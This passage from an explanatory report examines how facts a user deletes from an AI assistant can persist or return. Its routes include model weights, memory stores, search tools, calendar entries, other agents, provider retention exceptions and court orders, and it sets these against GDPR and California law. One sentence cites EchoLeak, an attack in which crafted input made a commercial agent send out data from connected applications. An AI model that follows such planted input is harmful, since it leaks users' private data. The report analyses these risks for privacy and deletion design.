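If the provider does train on chats, a fact deleted from either the model's weights or the memory store can return from the other. The model may recall Maya's diagnosis from its weights while answering a question, and the memory software may then save the reply. Or a leftover memory may enter a new chat, and the provider may train the next model on that chat. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) and propose deleting the fact from both places together.

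The method starts with the memory store so that the training step doesn't reintroduce what it is supposed to remove. It puts the deleted items on a blocklist that every search must check, then traces the summaries and other memories derived from them. Next, it retrains the model so that its answers to questions about the deleted items resemble those of a network with random weights, while its other answers stay correct.

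The test used a medical model with 2,000 stored memories and 100 exam questions for it to forget. The last column shows how well an attack can guess whether a question was in the training data, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| What the method cleans | Forgotten questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly | Guessing what was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
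| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The model still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, but this is hard to interpret because they are exam questions about general medicine, and the same model without any added memory gets 78% of such questions right. A test with invented patients would have been more informative, because nobody can work out a fact like Maya's diagnosis from medical knowledge alone.

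Wang and colleagues also ran a sequence they call Store, Query, Delete, Probe. The agent stored some questions and answers, retrieved them to answer a user, received a deletion request and then was asked more questions. Searches found the deleted items 100% of the time before the request and 0% afterwards, while the other items stayed available. The blocklist guarantees the 0% by removing deleted items from every result. As Xu and colleagues point out, the sequence also didn't include a later model update, so it didn't test whether the fact comes back over time. The main evidence for backflow is a single case study in the paper's supplement.

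The method also keeps a memory drawn from several sources if some of them remain. This preserves useful material, but if a profile entry drew on both Maya's diagnosis and a message about baking, deleting the diagnosis would leave the word "epilepsy" in the entry unless the software rewrote it.

### Looking the fact up again

An agent that can search has yet another route to an answer. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, compared three routes: the weights, an external memory built with mem0, and a search tool covering saved web pages. They used 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors and applied three unlearning methods to make two models forget ten of the authors. They scored each reply by how many words it shared with the correct answer:

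$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the reply} + \text{words in the correct answer}}.$$

The table shows percentages averaged over the three methods. Each cell gives the score for the forgotten authors, then the score for the others.

| What the agent can use | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | 43.6 / 43.4 |
| Weights, after unlearning | 39.5 / 44.5 | 19.9 / 25.3 |
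| The same, with memory | 40.9 / 62.6 | 26.5 / 51.0 |
| The same, with search | 15.9 / 21.6 | 9.9 / 13.0 |
| The same, with memory and search | 17.9 / 26.0 | 23.2 / 53.7 |

Unlearning the weights made both models worse at answering questions about the forgotten authors, but also about the others. It didn't teach them to say they don't know. The correct answer about one forgotten author was that the father was a lawyer and the mother a zoologist. One unlearned model instead described a childhood spent between city and countryside. With search it described a different author, and with memory and search it said the childhood was in Bangkok. Maya's twin would say that it doesn't know whether she has a medical condition. A model that invents one could harm her more than a model that remembers the truth.

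Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores what unlearning removed. In the clearest case, one method had cut Qwen's score for the forgotten authors to 16.8, the lowest of the three, but the complete agent then scored 36.9, the highest of the three. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the paper says in one place that the memory and the web pages contained nothing about the forgotten authors. If so, the memories can't have supplied the answers. Reading memories about other authors may have helped the model phrase its replies like the correct ones, which this score rewards.

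The low scores with search don't show successful forgetting either. Qwen returned an empty reply to as many as 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, and scores for the other authors fell too.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer answer, because its tools could find the forgotten facts. The tests covered public figures and the Harry Potter books, and measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answers. The scores are for a small model, Qwen3-4B.

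| Model | Tools | Public figures | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| Original | Yes | 74.6 | 43.3 |
| Unlearned | No | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| Unlearned | Yes | 68.6 | 29.8 |
| Unlearned, then trained not to look the facts up | Yes | 47.5 | 15.8 |

Tools undid most of the unlearning, and the unlearned models generally called them more often for questions about the forgotten facts. The extra training in the last row rewarded refusals and penalised both searching for a forgotten fact and stating it. It closed much of the gap, but the researchers warn that a model may still reveal a fact when a tool returns it in plain words.

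If Maya's diagnosis is on a public page, such as one where she raised money for an epilepsy charity, the assistant could still look it up after it is deleted from memory. Training the assistant not to do so would mean putting her diagnosis in training examples for a model that every customer shares.

### How a calendar restores the diagnosis

Private tools are the likelier route. In this continuation of Maya's story, the assistant writes to her calendar before she asks it to forget.

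| Date | What happens | Does the memory store state the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Maya asks for a reminder of her next check-up. The assistant consults her profile and adds "Epilepsy review, 7 May" to her calendar | Yes |
| 2 May | She asks it to forget her epilepsy. The software deletes the message and every memory derived from it | No |
| 4 May, morning | The assistant reads her calendar to plan the week | No |
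| 4 May, evening | The memory software saves a new fact: Maya has epilepsy and a review on 7 May | Yes |

The memory system worked correctly. The agent received the calendar entry on 4 May as a tool result, which is a new source record outside the closure of the 3 March message. Destroying the key does not stop the software from saving the fact again in new words, and neither does keeping a fingerprint of the deleted text.

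The software could prevent this by treating whatever the assistant writes to an outside tool as a derived memory. On 5 April it would record that the calendar entry came from the profile, and on 2 May it would find the entry along with the summaries. It should then ask Maya what to do with the entry, since she may want to keep the appointment but change its title to "Check-up". If she had typed the entry herself, the software would have to search her calendar for it.

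Another safeguard is a standing rule against saving health information. It applies to anything the assistant reads again and doesn't name the condition, but it would also stop the assistant from remembering a nut allergy.

Xu and colleagues extend the closure to include anything that could bring back the fact or its derivatives, such as an old snapshot. The extended closure usually includes more than the operator can change or inspect.

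### Copies that other people and agents hold

Suppose the assistant also emailed a hotel about Maya's epilepsy, mentioned it in a travel plan she shares with a friend, and told a travel company's agent.

| Holder | What Maya's assistant can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Her calendar | Edit or delete the entry | Copies on the calendars of people she invited |
| The hotel | Delete her copy of the email and ask the hotel to delete its own | The hotel's copy, its booking notes and any reply |
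| The shared travel plan | Edit the text | Earlier versions and her friend's downloads |
| The travel company's agent | Ask it to forget | That agent's summaries, and anyone it told |

Making the assistant forget how to use a tool wouldn't delete these copies. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method for making models forget chosen tools. When it made one model forget a fifth of its tools, the model's score on tasks needing them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the remaining tools hardly changed. But ToolDelete did not remove files or messages that the model had already produced.

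The travel company's agent may confirm the deletion request, but that may mean only that it received the message. It may also have copies that were offline at the time and reappear later. In June it could write to Maya's assistant about a ground-floor room "because of the epilepsy", which would give the assistant a new source record stating the diagnosis. The assistant also may not know about every copy. Xu and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a specially written input made a commercial agent send out data from its connected applications.

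One proposal is to report both the share of possible routes back to the deleted fact that have been tested and the share that passed. Suppose the provider counts each of the four holders of Maya's fact as one route. It finds no trace of the fact in the calendar or the travel plan, but can't inspect the hotel or the other agent. It should report that half the routes passed and half remain untested. Leaving out the two it can't inspect would raise the result to 100% without removing any copy of the fact. Even the full report covers only the listed routes at the time of the test.

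A survey of work up to August 2026 found no study that tests an agent's plans, its tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together.

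## What do providers and the law promise when a user deletes?

Maya can't check the places where her diagnosis may remain, so she has to rely on the provider's written promises and on what the law requires it to do. The terms below were on providers' websites in 2026.

### The memory and the conversation behind it

Assistants generally store a conversation separately from the memories made from it, and deleting one often leaves the other. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, and that deleting a saved memory "does not remove mentions of that information from past conversations". If the user leaves on the setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, it can still use a fact the user deleted from saved memories.

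OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They then have to check the memory summary, their other chats (including archived ones), their saved files and any connected apps. In effect the user works out the closure by hand. Maya would probably remember the chat of 3 March but might not think of the one on 5 April, when the assistant read her profile and wrote "Epilepsy review" in her calendar. ChatGPT may not help her find it, since OpenAI warns that the memory summary can omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Disconnecting the calendar stops ChatGPT from reading the entry again but does not delete the conversations that already used it.

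Anthropic recently changed what happens to Claude's memory when a user deletes a conversation. Under the older memory, Claude wrote one summary of a user's chats and refreshed it daily, and Anthropic promised that deleted conversations would drop out of it within 24 hours. The newer memory saves individual topics while the user is chatting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation no longer removes the entries made from it, and the user has to delete those one by one. The old design handled deletion better because the user didn't have to know which entries came from which chat, and refreshing a summary from the remaining chats is roughly the repair that worked for Saleh and colleagues. Only a small number of organisations still have the older memory.

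Claude has one control that comes close to "forget everything medical". When a user switches off the optional storage of sensitive topics, Claude removes the sensitive items already in memory. A full reset permanently deletes every memory. If an employer that provides Claude to its employees turns memory off, their entries stay in storage, and they can't view or delete them until the employer turns it back on.

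Deleting a chat does more in Google's Gemini. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it to personalise replies. This promise is about use, and it doesn't make clear whether deleting the chat also deletes the summaries and "personalised insights" that Google lists among the data Gemini generates, or only stops Gemini from consulting them. Deleting a chat also deletes documents and apps created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Any public link to the chat survives, and Google has a separate procedure for deleting it.

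Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months, but users can delete single items or the whole history sooner. They delete saved memories through a separate control. In the workplace version, an administrator can set a rule that deletes chats after three months, but Microsoft says that memories made from those chats remain and that administrators cannot set a retention rule for memories. Administrators can find and delete memories by hand with a legal search tool, where they appear in a folder among the user's contacts.

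Meta gave its assistant a memory in January 2025 and told users they could delete its memories at any time. That promise alone covers the list of memories, but not necessarily the chats they came from.

### How long the copies last

When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the screen immediately or almost immediately. Removing it from the company's systems takes longer, and every provider has exceptions.

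| Provider | Removes a deleted chat from its systems | Can keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Within 30 days | Chats it has already de-identified; anything it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking its rules, up to 2 years, and their safety scores, up to 7; feedback, 5 years |
| Google | Usually in about two months; encrypted backups last up to six | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

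If Maya deleted the 3 March chat on 2 May, OpenAI and Anthropic would have until 1 June to erase it. Google would normally finish in early July, because it allows up to a month to restore data deleted by mistake. Destroying a key would take far less time than any of these periods.

The exceptions to deletion matter more than the deadlines. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts any chat that the company had "already de-identified and disassociated" from the account. Even after a user deletes the whole account, OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* allows the company to keep "a limited set of data" where the law requires or permits it, and the law permits companies to keep much that it doesn't require them to keep. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company also keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied. A record containing only an account number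 and a date would be harmless, but one that included Maya's own wording would preserve her diagnosis.

Users can easily trigger Google's three-year exception by accident. Some of Google's reviewers work for outside contractors, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these contractors, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete those chats. When a user who has turned off saved activity sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. By rating a cake recipe, Maya could send Google the message that mentions her epilepsy.

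Anthropic is the most explicit provider about training. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user has allowed training. It won't train future models on chats the user has deleted, but deletion doesn't affect models already trained or training runs already in progress.

None of these documents promises that a deleted fact can't be inferred from what remains.

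### The court order that suspended deletion

In 2025 a court order suspended one of these promises for more than four months. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they suspected that users were deleting chats that contained evidence. On 13 May Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

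According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as developers whose contracts meant that OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It objected that the order was far too broad, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

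OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it was still storing a limited set of data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it, but that it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The set begins in April, before the order, presumably because of the 30-day deadline. A chat that a user deleted in late April was still on OpenAI's systems on 13 May. If Maya had deleted her chat on 2 May 2025, she would have been told that it would be gone by 1 June, but the order would have arrived before then.

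The publishers also asked for ordinary users' chats. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations from an earlier period, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. So a chat that a user never deleted can end up with the opposing lawyers, without the account name but possibly with personal details the user mentioned.

If a provider destroys a chat's encryption key when the user deletes the chat, a court can order it to stop destroying keys but can't recover those already destroyed. If the provider instead keeps deleted chats in a 30-day queue, a court can order it to preserve everything deleted in the past month.

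### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. An organisation must erase any "personal data concerning" a person "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The person may have withdrawn the consent on which the organisation relied, or objected to the use of the data when the organisation had no stronger reason to continue. The organisation may no longer need the data, or may never have had a lawful basis for using it. It normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months for difficult requests.

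The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, certain archives and research, and legal claims. The New York order does not fall under the exception for legal obligations, which covers only obligations under EU law or the law of an EU member state. OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims, or on some other argument. When asked whether the order broke the GDPR, the company said only that it was complying because it had to follow the law.

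The ground for erasure depends on the legal basis the provider claims for holding the data. Google tells European users that it relies on their consent for Gemini's memory, so Maya could withdraw her consent and demand erasure. For improving its products, which includes human review, Google relies on its "legitimate interests" instead, so she would have to object, and Google could reply that its reasons outweigh hers. Her right to have the same sentence about epilepsy erased can therefore be clear for one of Google's systems and disputable for another. Health data has extra protection under Article 9, which usually requires explicit consent, and this would strengthen her case in both.

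Article 19 covers copies that others hold. An organisation that erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided, in a case about the Austrian post office, that people who ask who received their data are generally entitled to the actual names, not only categories such as "advertisers". Maya's list would include the hotel and the travel company. This is the closest the law comes to a lineage that extends beyond the provider. But the duty may not apply if the assistant sent the email on her instructions and from her own account, because the provider can argue that she disclosed the diagnosis herself.

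### Are inferences personal data?

A model wrote the extracted fact, the summary and the profile entry about Maya. Article 17 covers them only if they count as her personal data.

In 2014, in *YS and Others*, the Court of Justice considered applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. It held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data but that the analysis itself was not. The Court took a much broader view three years later in *Nowak*, where an Irish trainee accountant asked for his marked exam script. It held that personal data includes opinions and assessments that relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect, so the examiner's comments were the candidate's data. It added that he might be entitled to have the script and the comments destroyed after a time. A profile entry reading "has epilepsy" is more clearly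 personal data than an examiner's comment.

Two later cases concern facts that were inferred rather than written down. In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that the name qualified for the protection reserved for sensitive data because someone's sexual orientation could be deduced from it. *Lindenapotheke*, decided in October 2024, is closer still to Maya's clues. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and the Court held that the customers' orders were health data even though the medicines needed no prescription. A customer might have been buying for somebody else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer.

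By that reasoning, the lamotrigine reminder is health data about Maya, and so very likely is the neurology clinic appointment, so she can demand that both be erased. But neither case was about erasing one fact that others still imply. If Maya asks the provider to erase only the fact that she has epilepsy, the rulings don't require it to find the three clues, and deleting her reminder without telling her might breach its duty to keep her data accurate and available. European law classifies the clues as the wide view of deletion would, but Maya has to name the ones she wants erased.

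The Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law should give people more protection against the inferences companies draw about them. In their reading of the case law, inferences are "economy class" personal data. People have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than the data they supplied themselves, and almost no control over how companies evaluate them. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for conclusions that are hard to verify and either invasive or damaging. Before drawing such a conclusion, a company would have to justify why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why it matters for the decision, and whether the method is reliable. The person could challenge the conclusion afterwards.

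The rulings of 2022 and 2024 answered part of their complaint, since deduced facts now get the strong protection, but the rest still stands. If the assistant concluded from the lamotrigine that Maya has epilepsy, when she takes it for bipolar disorder, their proposal would let her contest the entry. It wouldn't help with conclusions the assistant hasn't drawn yet, which are the main concern of inference-level deletion.

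### When a copy stops being about anyone

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers data under the providers' exceptions depends on what they mean by "de-identified". Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. Data that can be linked back to a person with additional information is still personal.

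The test in Recital 26 is whether a reader could tell that a record concerns Maya, while inference-level deletion concerns what a reader who already knows that could conclude. Records inside her account are easy to identify as hers because they are attached to her name. Copies that have left the account are harder to judge. A chat without an account number may still mention her street, her employer and her clinic, and language models are good at guessing other personal details from text, as Staab and colleagues showed with Reddit comments. The Recital 26 test also depends on the available technology, so a copy that was anonymous in 2020 may not be anonymous now.

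Disconnecting data from an account can also prevent the person it describes from having it erased. Under Article 11, a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to honour an erasure request unless the person supplies enough information to find it. Maya would have to describe her chat in enough detail for Google to recognise it among the reviewed chats, which means repeating what she wanted erased.

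In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities coordinate, gave the opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data, either by extracting it from the model or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The board set no numerical threshold, and repeated sampling and rounding of weights have shown that the likelihood depends a great deal on how hard the tester tries.

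In September 2025 the Court of Justice loosened the test a little. The case concerned comments that an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data isn't automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people, although it remains personal for whoever holds the key. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a version of this rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In February 2026 the board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, saying it went well beyond the ruling. Under the proposal, more of the copies that providers keep for years could fall outside the law if the company holding them couldn't identify anyone.

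### How well companies comply

The European Data Protection Board's annual joint review for 2025 covered erasure, and 32 authorities across Europe took part, some by questionnaire and some through formal investigations. In early 2026 they reported that many organisations lacked a proper internal procedure for erasure requests, had trouble deciding how long to keep data, and didn't know how to deal with backups. Some used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. These problems arose mostly in ordinary databases, where a customer's record sits in a known row, and erasure is harder in memory that a model writes and rewrites.

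There has been little enforcement against AI companies. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that the company had the fine set aside in court. Companies can also comply only partly without anyone noticing. Ohrimenko had to question three assistants to find that facts persisted in them.

### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit than the GDPR about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's characteristics, behaviour or predispositions. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences on request even if it generated them internally. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, so the law can apply to a model's weights.

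California's right to delete is narrower than its right to know. A business has to delete personal information that it "has collected from the consumer", while the GDPR covers data "concerning" the person, wherever it came from. Read literally, the California wording covers Maya's message but may not cover the profile entry that the model wrote from it. A business can comply by de-identifying the data instead of erasing it, and it can leave backups alone until it next restores or uses them. One exception lets it keep data for internal uses that a consumer would reasonably expect.

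Protection for sensitive information has a related gap. Californians can limit how businesses use data such as health details, but this right doesn't cover data that a business processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. In its US policy, OpenAI likewise states that it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". An assistant can note Maya's lamotrigine to remind her to take it without contradicting that statement, even if a reader could infer her condition from the note.

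California's rules for data brokers go further. Brokers sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Under the Delete Act of 2023, a resident can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website called DROP, which opened to the public in January 2026. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching data, including, under the state's regulations, any inferences they based on it. They must also repeat the deletion when they acquire new data about the same person. That rule addresses the problem Maya had on 4 May, when the fact she had deleted came back from her calendar, but it doesn't apply to what her assistant remembers, because the provider has a direct relationship with her.

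### Which level each promise reaches

The table matches the promises to the four levels of deletion, assuming everyone keeps their word. The last column lists what could still reveal Maya's diagnosis.

| Promise | Level it reaches | What could still reveal the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Part of answer level, since it only reduces mentions | Everything in storage |
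| ChatGPT: delete the saved memory | Storage level, for that entry only | The 3 March chat and any later one |
| ChatGPT or Claude: delete the conversation | Storage level, for the message | The saved memories |
| Gemini: delete the conversation | Storage level for the message; Gemini also stops using it to personalise replies | Copies that reviewers have read, the three clues |
| Claude's older memory: delete the conversation | Derivation level, for the summary | The three clues |
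| Any provider: delete the account | Inference level, within the account | Exceptions, trained models, other people's copies |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Derivation level, if Maya has a valid ground | The three clues, unless she asks for those too |
| California's right to delete | Storage level, for what Maya supplied | Perhaps the profile entry, and the three clues |
| California's DROP | Derivation level, at data brokers | Everything the assistant holds |

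Deleting the account is the only option that removes the three clues without Maya having to recognise them. It reaches the strictest level by removing everything, so she would have to find another way to remember her tablets.
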